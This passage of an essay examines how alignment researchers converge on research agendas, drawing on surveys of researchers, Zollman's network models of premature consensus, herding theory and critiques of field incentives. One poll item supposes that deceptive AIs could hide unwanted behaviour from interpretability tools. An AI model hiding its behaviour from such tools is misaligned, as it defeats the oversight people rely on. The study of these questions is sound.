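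It can't explain the error about explainable models, since the true figure was 50%. But the average guesses for the three "wrong track" statements in the table were almost the same, at 35% to 38%. Respondents may have had a default guess for how many people dislike any line of research, and little idea which lines their colleagues doubted most. If so, they were uninformed about explainable models, which is a milder problem than being confidently wrong.

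Some of the gaps between guessed and actual views may also come from the sample. Respondents guessed the views of the whole target group, but Michael and colleagues could compare those guesses only with the views of people who answered. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the field's professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of the association. If the underrepresented researchers had more faith in scaling than the respondents did, the guesses were more accurate than they appear.

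A hidden majority can be wrong. Michael and colleagues noted a year after their survey that GPT-4 and further gains from scaling might have changed people's minds. If researchers in 2022 had known how few of their colleagues believed in scaling, some might have abandoned work that turned out to matter.

### The closest test in alignment

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, applied the same method to the alignment community in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think" on a five-point scale, and later rated how well the same statements described the views of the alignment community as a whole.

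On average, respondents predicted the community's ranking of research directions accurately. Evaluations and interpretability ranked highest, followed by practical work on current models, such as removing deception or editing what a model has learned. Respondents were less excited about getting AI to solve alignment, and least excited about theory.

This counts against one version of pluralistic ignorance, in which most researchers privately prefer theory but each thinks everyone else prefers interpretability. Averages are a fair test of this version because errors in the same direction would not cancel out.

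But the ranking shows only which directions people preferred to others. A researcher can put interpretability first and still give it a 5% chance of working. Respondents could also have guessed the order by looking at where people work. AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists who don't do technical alignment work suggests that people use such cues. Those respondents expected their community to rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but it preferred global health, animal welfare and research into which causes deserve priority. Their guesses matched the distribution of funding better than they matched the community's views. Among alignment researchers, private opinion may have matched visible activity.

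The alignment researchers misjudged each other on several other subjects:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but thought that their colleagues did.
- Most rejected the idea that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but expected the community to accept it.
- They were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought others were.
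- More than 55% wanted the field to become more multidisciplinary, while they expected a lukewarm response.

People overestimated their colleagues' pessimism about progress, which is the opposite of what hidden doubt would produce. They also misjudged their colleagues' views on capabilities, and that error could affect which agendas they choose. Someone with an idea that might also make AI more powerful could drop it for fear of disapproval that few colleagues would feel.

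Most respondents also thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment before AGI, and that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly. It seems odd that they ranked theory, where few people work, as the least promising direction. They may have thought the missing approaches weren't on the survey's list. Or each may have wanted more variety in the field without wanting to do unusual work herself, which would be understandable if such work is bad for a career.

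Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious, and that the field has settled on a suboptimal strategy as a result. The survey had no question about the reasons for these preferences, so this is a guess. AE Studio also specialises in neglected approaches and would benefit if funders accepted this explanation.

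### Whether the volunteers were typical

One LessWrong reader doubted that the respondents were the people most readers would picture as "alignment researchers". The reader had started the survey but abandoned it, partly because it seemed unlikely to attract a useful set of respondents. A little-known company was running it, which the reader thought would put many people off. The reader believed the sample consisted mainly of junior people, many of them not fully employed in alignment.

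AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents were receiving funding for their alignment work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

The reply shows that most respondents were doing alignment research, but it doesn't show that they were typical of alignment researchers. The list of employers includes any organisation with at least one employee who answered. Only about 40% of respondents had been involved in the field for two years or more. If a field grew by 21% a year, the rate estimated in one count for technical AI safety in 2025, and nobody left, about two thirds of its members would have been there that long. Turnover or faster growth before 2024 could explain some of the difference, but newcomers were probably overrepresented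 in the sample.

This affects the comparisons as well as the opinions. Respondents were guessing what the whole community thought, including senior staff at AI companies who may have ignored the survey. If those people expected AGI sooner than the respondents did, the guesses about timelines may have been roughly correct. Likewise, the accurate prediction of the ranking shows that the guesses matched the respondents' own preferences, but not necessarily everyone's.

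### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Opinions, particularly about AI timelines, may have changed a great deal since the AE Studio survey in 2024. Later surveys provide better information about some agendas, but none seems to have repeated the comparison with colleagues' views.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, came closest to asking people about their own work. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, mostly authors of relevant papers, to assess 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. They encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew well. The 53 who took part rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on how much progress $10 million would buy over two years.

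"Feature and circuit analysis", the part of interpretability that tries to identify a network's components and how they work together, ranked 60th of the 76 areas that had enough ratings, and the experts disagreed about it more than about any other area but one. Seven experts rated its importance, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of seven whole-number ratings give those figures. In both, nobody was neutral, and either two or three of the seven disagreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce severe harm from AI.

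By contrast, "validating and applying interpretability methods" ranked 13th and was among the five areas with the most agreement. Some people who consider themselves experts in interpretability therefore seem to doubt one of its central activities but support validating and applying its methods. Seven ratings are far too few to estimate how common the doubt is. O'Brien and colleagues could not verify whether respondents worked on the areas they rated, and did not ask them what they thought other experts would say.

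The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers that 59 people gave in February 2026 before a summit on existential risk. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields that most needed significantly more resources, which placed it tenth of 14. The question was about extra resources, so this result doesn't necessarily show doubt about technical work. Someone who thought technical research was both essential and well funded would have picked other fields. Attendees also wrote memos for the summit, in which they disagreed about whether getting AI to do alignment research is a real strategy or just a hope. So at least some leaders express doubts about a prominent plan to their peers.

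One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas, and presented the resulting agreement as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the event attracted people of a particular outlook, but thought many had answered the survey before reading the memos. If the critic is right, the survey could mislead newcomers about what experienced researchers believe.

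In the summer of 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, polled a broader audience on the EA Forum. It ran the polls because people it spoke to had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) began in June with questions such as whether research on giving AI specific values is underrated compared with research on controlling it. A second set followed in July, after 14 researchers had privately answered most of the same questions.

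CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares how forum users and the panel answered the July polls, which drew 1,444 votes in total. Of the forum users who voted on the question, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which reverse-engineer neural networks. The panel was split, leaning only slightly towards agreement.

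Doubts about whether interpretability can catch a deceptive AI are therefore common among these voters, and the result is public, so a doubter who reads the forum is less likely to think she is alone. But a researcher might agree with the statement and still pursue the agenda, either to use the tools on models that aren't trying to hide anything or to make the tools harder to fool.

Neither group guessed what the other believed, so the difference between the panel and the forum doesn't show that either misperceived the other. The panel was also unusual. One commenter counted about five of its 14 members who mainly research animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML agreed that it should have made the panel's leanings clearer. Another commenter on the July polls found the questions so vague that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions.

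### Asking people about their own agenda

None of these surveys measured whether the people working on an agenda doubt it and think their teammates don't. A survey of the whole field could easily miss this. Suppose 200 researchers answer, of whom 30 work on a popular agenda. Eighteen of those 30 doubt the agenda, as do 42 of the other 170, so 30% of all respondents have doubts. If everyone guesses that 30% of the field has doubts, the survey will show no misperception. Yet each of the 18 doubters working on the agenda may believe that hardly anyone on their team agrees with them.

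A better survey would put questions like these to everyone who works on one agenda, such as sparse coding:

- If this agenda had all the people and money it could use for five years, how likely is it that the results would noticeably reduce the danger from AI systems more capable than today's?
- What percentage of the other people working on it would put that chance below 20%? Give a range that you are 80% sure contains the answer.
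- Would you advise a newcomer with your skills to join this agenda?
- Have you told your colleagues about your most serious doubt?

The range in the second question would help separate people who are confidently wrong from those who have no idea. The third question matters because a researcher can think an agenda will probably fail and still consider it the best available option. The last question would show whether doubters had kept quiet or had spoken without changing anyone's impression.

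Getting enough answers would be difficult. If 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding and one in ten responds, as in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, there will be five to ten answers. The survey would need support from team leaders, but that might make doubters afraid of being identified.

One solution is to have each person toss a coin in private before answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether she puts the agenda's chance of success below 20%. She says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere, but the true share of doubters is about twice the share of yeses, minus one. If 80% say yes, about 60% have doubts. With 60 respondents, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish widespread doubt from rare doubt but not to detect a small gap.

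Even a large gap wouldn't show that false beliefs about colleagues were keeping people on the agenda. To test whether they were, the organisers could show the results to a random half of the respondents and check a year later how many in each half had published a critique or moved to other work. If the two halves behaved alike, and the other half hadn't heard the results, something else was probably keeping people on the agenda.

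## How dense networks can settle on an agenda too early

Researchers who voice every doubt and publish every result can still settle on the worse of two agendas. This can happen when only the people working on an agenda produce evidence about it, because if they all leave, no new result can show that leaving was a mistake. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal analysed a general form of this problem in 1998. Zollman (2007) applied their analysis to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* and found that a group can be more likely to pick the better method if its members see fewer of each other's results.

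### Learning only from what people try

In the simplest version, an established method is known to succeed half the time, while a new method succeeds with a probability of either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and it isn't known which. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slang name for a slot machine, because a gambler can learn how often a machine pays only by playing it.

Each researcher starts with her own estimate of the chance that the new method is the better one. In each round she uses whichever method looks better to her, so she tries the new one only if her estimate is above 50%. She then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she has links with, and revises her estimate. Work with the established method tells her nothing about the new one. If the odds are the chance that the new method is better divided by the chance that it is worse, then after s successes and f failures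 with it,

new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε)]^(s − f)

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, A to D, who disagree about a new treatment. To fit it to the formula, suppose that the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time and that each researcher tries one treatment per round. C and D start out slightly or fairly optimistic about the new treatment, so they try it. It is better, but both attempts fail, which has a 16% chance of happening. Each failure divides the odds that the new treatment works 60% of the time by 1.5.

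| Researcher | Starting estimate that the new treatment is better | After seeing both failures | After seeing only her own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the four share their results, nobody tries the new treatment again, and they never find out that it works better. If D hadn't heard about C's failure, she would have tried it again.

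The group can also abandon the better treatment later. If someone's attempts succeed 60% of the time, the probability that she ever has j more failures than successes is (0.4/0.6)^j. When the four share everything, the last of them gives up once failures lead by two, which eventually happens 44% of the time. If C and D see only their own results, C has a 67% chance of giving up, since she stops once her failures lead by one, and D has a 44% chance, since she stops once hers lead by two. The chance that both give up is then 30%. Anyone who keeps going can later show the others a long record of success.

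Publishing the evidence would prevent a lasting information cascade on the wrong option, but it doesn't help in the bandit model, where everyone can already see the evidence. Because they share it, they all stop trying the alternative at the same time, and learning ends.

### Sparse and complete networks

Zollman simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers with random starting estimates. The new method was only slightly better than the established one, succeeding 50.1% of the time. Each researcher made 1,000 attempts per round. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the established method or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of the new one. Zollman ran each network 10,000 times.

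In a complete network, each researcher saw everyone's results, while in a ring each saw only those of two neighbours. Researchers in the ring found the better method more often at every network size, but took much longer.

In a complete network, where everyone sees every result, the group keeps testing the new method for as long as its most optimistic member does. Suppose she starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour and is right. If evidence arrives in small amounts, there is still about a one-in-nine chance that a run of bad luck will at some point bring her below even odds and end the testing. For ten researchers with random starting estimates, the average chance of failure is also about one in nine, so the group succeeds about 89% of the time, compared with about 97% for a ring of ten.

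Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people. The proportion of possible links present in a network predicted its success better than any other common measure of structure. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. Unlucky results affected only people near their source in such networks. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in a complete network as in the most reliable one.

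Bala and Goyal had found something similar in an infinitely long line of people who each see only their neighbours. The line always settles on the right answer, but it can fail if everyone also watches the same few people, whom the economists called a royal family. A famous lab or a widely read forum might have that effect on a research field. But Zollman found that a ring with one member whom everybody could see did better than the complete network, where everyone was equally visible. This suggests that prominence is not the main problem.

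All these figures apply when the new method is better. If it is worse, every network eventually abandons it, and a complete network does so sooner. Limiting communication therefore slows the rejection of bad ideas, and most new ideas in research are probably bad.

### Stubborn researchers

In 2010 Zollman extended the model by making researchers unsure about both methods and varying how firmly they held their starting opinions. When opinions were easy to shift, the ring again did best. When researchers started out as confident as if they had already seen thousands of trials, the complete network did best, because its members kept testing both methods until they had shared a lot of evidence.

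Stubborn researchers in a ring did badly because they saw too little evidence to change their minds, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Either stubbornness or limited communication could prevent premature consensus, but the two together could prevent any consensus. Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for researchers to test them and then gives way to agreement.

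This conclusion is a partial defense of researchers who seem unreasonably attached to an unpopular agenda. Even if they are wrong about its prospects, they may help the field by continuing to produce evidence about it. However, they must publish what they find and be willing to give up eventually.

### The case of stomach ulcers

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid, but in the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. On the usual account, researchers had dropped the bacterial theory because of a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His staining method was unsuited to detecting the kind that causes ulcers. Zollman thought the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the study or believed it.

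Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still pursuing the bacterial theory when Palmer published. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the preceding decade. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word built on it. Researchers had apparently already dropped the theory, partly because of failed replications and the success of an operation that reduced stomach acid.

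The search left out papers in other languages, and a database had labelled many of the papers automatically. But four out of 162 is so few that Palmer's study can hardly have caused the collapse. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read mistake also reaches more people who might notice it. They doubt that historians will easily find another case in which too much communication led scientists to abandon a good theory. Without such a case, the evidence for the effect comes mainly from simulations and laboratory groups.

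### How far the result holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage depended on the new method being only very slightly better. The table shows why, for groups of ten who each make 1,000 attempts per round. Its middle column gives the chance that one researcher gets fewer than 500 successes in a round, which wrongly suggests that the new method is worse.

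| Success rate of the better method | Chance that one round misleads | Ring's advantage over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | under 2 percentage points |
| 52.5% | 5% | none |

Smaller rounds restored the advantage, because researchers reacted to short runs of luck. Larger groups reduced it, because a large group with random starting opinions nearly always includes somebody too optimistic to give up early. With 100 researchers and a 50.1% success rate, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the ring 1,977.

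The effect can reverse when researchers explore more. Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. When researchers did so 5% of the time, the ring did better than the complete network. At 35%, the complete network did better because the group was already exploring enough and gained from sharing its findings.

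In a 2016 draft, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In the milder published version, they say that their findings should lower confidence in the effect "to some degree". In both versions, they argue that a field has better ways to guard against early consensus, such as having some people keep testing unpopular options or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. These remedies let everyone use all the evidence.

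Their objection to hiding results is convincing, but it doesn't affect most of Zollman's explanation. The groups in his simulations went wrong because too few people kept testing the new method. Cutting links was one way to keep more people testing it, though it had serious drawbacks.

### Other models and experiments with people

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and colleagues, 2024) compared six families of models. In all of them, groups reached better final solutions, though more slowly, when something kept their members from agreeing too soon, such as a sparse network, occasional instead of constant contact, mistakes in copying, or reluctance to switch. In one model from 1991, organisations learned more when new members were slow to adopt the organisation's beliefs. This suggests that a fellowship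 could do harm by leading newcomers to adopt its mentors' views too quickly.

Many of these models treat a problem as a landscape in which height represents quality. People improve a solution by taking small steps uphill, and can get stuck on a low peak because every step from there leads down. If everyone copies the best solution so far, they all end up on the same peak, whereas with less copying some may start climbing a higher one.

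In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) tested this with 180 people trained in statistics. In each of eight trials, two groups spent 15 rounds building a model to predict something, such as a company's weekly sales. The groups had the same data and starting solutions. Each person in one group could see the four best solutions from anyone else in the group, while each person in the other could see the solutions of four fixed neighbours.

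After the first round, average solutions were 69% better in the fully connected groups, but by the end, the sparsely connected group had found the better solution in all eight trials. Half of the sparse groups and none of the fully connected groups found the best possible model. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but good early solutions spread more slowly in the sparse groups. People there kept working on more varied solutions, so the same amount of exploration covered a wider range of possibilities.

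The experiment's design favoured this outcome. When a participant's change made a solution worse, the software restored the old one, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach a better solution later. Participants could earn at most $10, and they could see from an immediate score which solution was best.

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested groups on a problem where each discovery builds on earlier ones. According to *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, participants mixed virtual ingredients, and the most powerful one required combining the products of two separate lines of discovery. More than half of the groups that worked in pairs and periodically changed partners managed this, but no group whose members could all see each other's work did. If the best approach to alignment combines several agendas, this experiment is more relevant than one in which a single option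 is best.

In a large study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, however, fully connected groups did best even on problems with many peaks. Smaldino and colleagues explain that the participants kept trying different things even though they could see everyone's solutions. In a later study of a similar task, people noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it. Alignment researchers can do the same by choosing an agenda because few people work on it.

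The best network also depends on how people copy. In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016, *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*) found that sparse networks did better when people copied the best performer they could see, while well-connected networks did better when people copied the most common solution. In the second case, a solution spread only after several people had arrived at it. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025, *Copy or collaborate?*) found that groups whose members use their connections only to copy better performers often do worse than the same people working alone.

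The experiments support variety more consistently than they support sparse networks. Each experiment also gave people a score to aim for. In most of the models Smaldino and colleagues reviewed, people likewise agree about which of two solutions is better. Alignment researchers often disagree about that, even when they have seen the same results.

### How closely connected alignment researchers are

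Alignment research looks like a dense network, though there seems to be no published map of who sees whose results. A Transformer article describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings in a few cities, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. According to the article, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without several close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Staff also move between organisations. METR, for example, began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder.

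In the bandit model, a link means that one researcher sees another's results, whether or not they are friends. LessWrong and Twitter already provide these links for published work, regardless of where people live. Shared offices matter more for unpublished results. A researcher can mention over lunch that a method failed, which gives her colleagues valuable evidence they would otherwise never get. But if the failure was bad luck, several people may drop the method before anyone has written down what went wrong.

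The network also has gaps. AI companies hold back some results, and much safety research has few links to academia. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed reasons why safety researchers outside academia don't publish at machine learning conferences, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer treats this insularity as a weakness, and it is one when results need checking. But in Zollman's model, a second community that pays little attention to the first can keep an alternative alive. That would help alignment only if academics are working on the alternative and safety researchers eventually learn the results.

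Funders can make a field more tightly connected than its communication network alone would. Suppose ten teams study the same agenda and never speak to each other, but all depend on one funder. If two disappointing results lower the funder's estimate of the agenda below its threshold, all ten teams may have to stop, including those whose own results were good. Even stubborn teams can't continue if they can't pay salaries. Mentors can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a fellow usually can't continue with an agenda after her mentor has dropped it.

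### Whether alignment is in the range where the effect holds

Alignment has at least two of the three features that, according to Rosenstock and colleagues, make early consensus likely. Researchers find it hard to tell good agendas from bad ones, and each researcher produces only a few substantial results a year. One failed six-month project is a much smaller sample than 1,000 attempts, yet it may be enough to make someone abandon an agenda.

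The third feature is a small number of researchers. A field of roughly 600 people is large by the model's standards. If their opinions varied as randomly as in the simulations, someone would almost certainly keep testing any decent agenda. But researchers who defer to the same people start with similar opinions, so the opinions of a hundred of them might be no more varied than those of five independent people. With five, the earlier arithmetic gives a failure rate of nearly a quarter instead of 1%. The group able to test an agenda can also be much smaller than the field. If only a few mathematicians understand it well enough, two discouraging results could end work on it.

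The survival of small agendas is evidence that the problem is not severe. The learning-theoretic agenda has about three full-time researchers, who have continued although nearly everyone else chose other agendas. They correspond to the stubborn researchers in Zollman's second model. In that model, one researcher can test a method as well as anyone. But three people may be too few to develop a real agenda far enough to get informative results, so it can survive for years without a fair test.

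Alignment is therefore probably in the range where dense communication could end the testing of a good agenda too early. It is much less certain that this has happened. To show that it has, researchers would need to find an agenda that lost most of its people after a few widely shared failures and later turned out to work. The ulcer case shows how easily checking the dates can undermine such a story.

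### When results say little about an agenda's final value

Both sides of the debate about Zollman's model assume that enough testing reveals the better method. The amount needed grows quickly as the methods become harder to tell apart. Someone who starts undecided needs about 57 attempts on average to become 99% sure of a method that works 60% of the time. At 51% the average is about 5,700, and at 50.1% it is about 574,000. If evidence about alignment agendas is as weak as in the last case, researchers pursuing different agendas won't reach well-founded agreement in any useful time, whatever their network looks like.

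Results on current models may also provide almost no evidence about whether an agenda will work on much more capable ones. Suppose an agenda produces good results on current models 70% of the time if it will eventually work on the more capable ones, and 65% of the time if it won't. Ten good results in a row should raise the estimated chance that it will work from 50% to only 68%. If the two rates were equal, no number of results should change anyone's estimate, and the choice of agenda would depend on starting opinions, deference and funding. Researchers would still spread those opinions by communicating, but they would not be learning from evidence.

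Worse, results could mislead every team in the same direction. If a flawed method happens to work on today's models, each new paper will draw more people to it. Zollman's remedy, a sparser network, works because a researcher's colleagues are unlikely to share her bad luck. It can't correct an error that appears in every team's results, so a sparse network would reach the same wrong conclusion more slowly.

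Limiting communication is therefore a poor policy for alignment as a whole, especially if very capable AI arrives soon. It makes more sense as a temporary measure for checking a specific claim. The scientists who produced the first image of a black hole split into four teams that worked separately and compared images only afterwards. Several alignment teams could test a deception detector in the same way, agreeing beforehand on when to publish.

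When nobody can yet test the value of competing agendas, somebody has to deliberately fund a variety of them. Zollman notes in his review of the field that exploration is a public good, because the person who explores a less promising option bears the burden while everyone benefits from what she learns. A funder could put most of its money into the agendas it thinks best and guarantee several years' support to a few capable teams working on others. It should agree with these teams in advance which results would count as failure, so that one unlucky experiment doesn't end the work and a hopeless agenda doesn't continue indefinitely.

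## Telling herding from justified convergence

Suppose ten researchers have joined an agenda that initially had even odds of being promising, and each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. If they all judged independently, each favourable signal multiplied the odds in the agenda's favour by 7/3, so the odds are about 4,800 to 1. If the last eight copied the first two, as in the cascades that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, the odds are only about 3 to 1, even though the same number of researchers joined.

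Ten people could also have joined for other reasons:

| How the ten came to join | Odds that the agenda is promising |
|---|---|
| Each followed an independent signal | 4,784 to 1 |
| The last eight copied the first two | 3 to 1 |
| All relied on one published result that was 95% likely to be right | 19 to 1 |
| All relied on one published result that was 70% likely to be right | 2.3 to 1 |
| All took the only places on offer | 1 to 1 |

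Convergence can be justified even if nobody assessed the agenda independently, provided the shared evidence was good. But the number of people who accepted that evidence does not indicate its quality.

Unanimity suggests copying when signals are poor. If each signal is right 70% of the time, ten independent researchers will all join a promising agenda less than 3% of the time, because at least one of them will nearly always have a misleading signal. In a cascade, all ten join 59.5% of the time. After seeing all ten join, someone who had thought independence and copying equally likely should favour copying by about 28 to 1. If signals were right 95% of the time, the odds would be less than 2 to 1. Unanimity therefore helps identify copying only if one already knows that the evidence for the agenda is weak, and people usually disagree about how strong that evidence is.

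Newcomers to alignment also rarely see who considered an agenda and declined. If 50 people assessed an agenda independently and only ten joined, those ten would look as impressive to a newcomer as if nobody had declined, even though the full record, including the 40 who declined, would count heavily against the agenda.

### Manski's reflection problem

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the economist Charles Manski (1993) called this kind of difficulty the reflection problem. It arises when someone observes how the members of a group behave and tries to work out whether the group's average behaviour influences them. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compared this to watching a person and a mirror image move together without knowing any optics. However long the observer watched, they could not tell whether the image was causing the person's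 movements, the person was causing the image's, or both were responding to something else.

A simplified version of Manski's model shows why more data may not help with research agendas either. Suppose that each fellowship cohort reads a different set of papers before choosing an agenda, and that everyone in a cohort reads the same set. Let z be 1 if the papers favour a particular agenda and 0 if they are neutral. Let y be the resulting rise in the share of the cohort that joins, γ the direct effect of the papers, and β the strength of each member's response to the others' choices. Then

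y = βy + γz, so y = γz / (1 − β)

If favourable papers raise the share by 20 percentage points, γ may be 20 and β zero, which would mean that nobody copied. The same increase would also result if γ were 10 and β 0.5, in which case copying doubled the effect of the papers. Data from more cohorts would measure the increase more precisely but would not distinguish between these possibilities.

Manski (1991) showed in a draft of the article that the two effects can be separated only if the characteristics that define a group are related to those that directly affect its members, but not too closely. For example, if only some members of each cohort had read the papers, an observer could check whether the others joined more often when more of their colleagues had read them. Even this would not prove copying, since the readers might have explained the papers to everyone else.

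Manski thought that economists and sociologists could hold very different views of social influence and never converge, because they could not settle the question with data on behaviour. Supporters and critics of a popular alignment agenda have the same problem if they argue only from how many researchers work on it.

### Reacting to the same news

Financial economists face a similar problem when many investors buy or sell at once. If interest rates rise and everyone sells shares, each investor may simply be responding to the news. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding".

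Apparent herding can also arise because people have different options. In one of their examples, local investors can buy only their own country's shares and bonds, while foreigners can buy those of both countries. If interest rates fall abroad, foreigners buy from locals, and the two groups look like herds, one buying and one selling, although nobody has copied anyone. Alignment researchers inside AI companies can study unreleased models, while most outsiders can't. If the insiders all move to one agenda and the outsiders to another, the reason may be this difference in access rather than copying.

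Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that telling the two kinds of herding apart "may even be impossible". They suggest removing the effect of public news, then looking for any clustering that remains. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), many earlier studies of financial herding looked for statistical clustering and treated whatever they found as herding.

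Testing an alignment agenda for herding would mean estimating how many people a new result or a free software tool would have attracted anyway. Any remaining crowding could come from a cascade, concern for reputation or pay. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubted that anyone could separate these causes without data on what people expected when they chose.

They regard spurious herding in finance as efficient, but in research it can still leave too few people on other agendas.

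### Selection without imitation

An agenda can become crowded even if newcomers spread evenly across agendas and never look at each other's choices. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks this happens mainly because the field retains people who work on easy problems.

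In his example, Alice and Bob are new alignment researchers with computer science degrees from a mid-tier university. Each gets a short grant or a place on a programme such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. In other versions, she burns out, or her funders notice she has produced nothing and stop paying her.

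Bob spends the same months on debate between AIs. He produces some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to solve any problem likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. But progress on those problems is very hard to measure, whereas anyone can see that Bob has results. If the same thing happens to enough people, most of the field ends up working on problems where results come easily, whether or not those problems matter.

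Suppose that 100 people start on an easy agenda and 100 on a hard one, and that every six months 90% of the first group and 50% of the second continue. After two years, about 66 people are still on the easy agenda and six on the hard one, even though nobody copied, deferred or hid a doubt. Newcomers may take this difference as evidence that the easy agenda is better, so selection can produce the early lead that a cascade or social proof then enlarges.

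Wentworth also thinks many people avoid hard problems from the start, and this part of his account does involve social influence. His third character, Carol, glimpses the central difficulty of ELK, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier. Most often, he says, people like Carol never ask whether the easier work helps, because their friends treat it as useful.

### Easy problems may be the right ones

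A later reviewer of Wentworth's post answered that much of what he criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100, and one more researcher would raise the chance of solving it by 0.1 percentage points. Her expected contribution is 0.1. If an easier problem is worth 5 and she would raise the chance of solving it by 10 percentage points, her expected contribution is 0.5. She and everyone else in her position should choose the easier problem.

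The answer changes if the easier work is worthless unless somebody also solves the hard problem. If there is only a 1% chance that anyone will, her expected contribution to the easier problem falls to 0.005, and she should work on the hard one. Wentworth and his critics disagree mostly about how much the value of the easier work depends on solving the hard problem. His selection model can't be used to resolve this disagreement, and he acknowledges that it would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

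In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao argued that work that looks like an evasion of the hard problem can turn out to be a step towards solving it. For years, some language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching unrelated to real intelligence, yet scaling up those networks produced enormous progress. Wentworth accepted the point in general but thought that in alignment it was often clear that such work would not help solve the problem.

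Another commenter called the Alice and Bob example massively overconfident. Theoretical objections show that ELK and debate could fail in the worst case, but not that imperfect versions would be useless in practice. If so, Bob may be making progress and Alice may have given up too soon.

Tractability can't fully justify the way funders choose, however, because a lack of results after six months doesn't prove that a problem is intractable. One commenter noted that Einstein worked on one of his main questions for about ten years without publishable results on it. Another pointed out that when good work produces no such results for years, funders struggle to decide whom to support. Even a funder who wanted to back hard problems would have trouble telling whether a researcher without results was making progress.

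### What companies reward

Company incentives can also draw researchers to the same work. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic gradually came to count a lot of work that improved their products as alignment research. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers at all three companies helped build larger language models and then used RLHF on them, which produced the modern chatbot.

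Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks many of them were rationalising what they already wanted to do. For instance, a colleague at OpenAI justified teaching a model to browse the web by saying that a model able to look things up would be more honest. The project, WebGPT, became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

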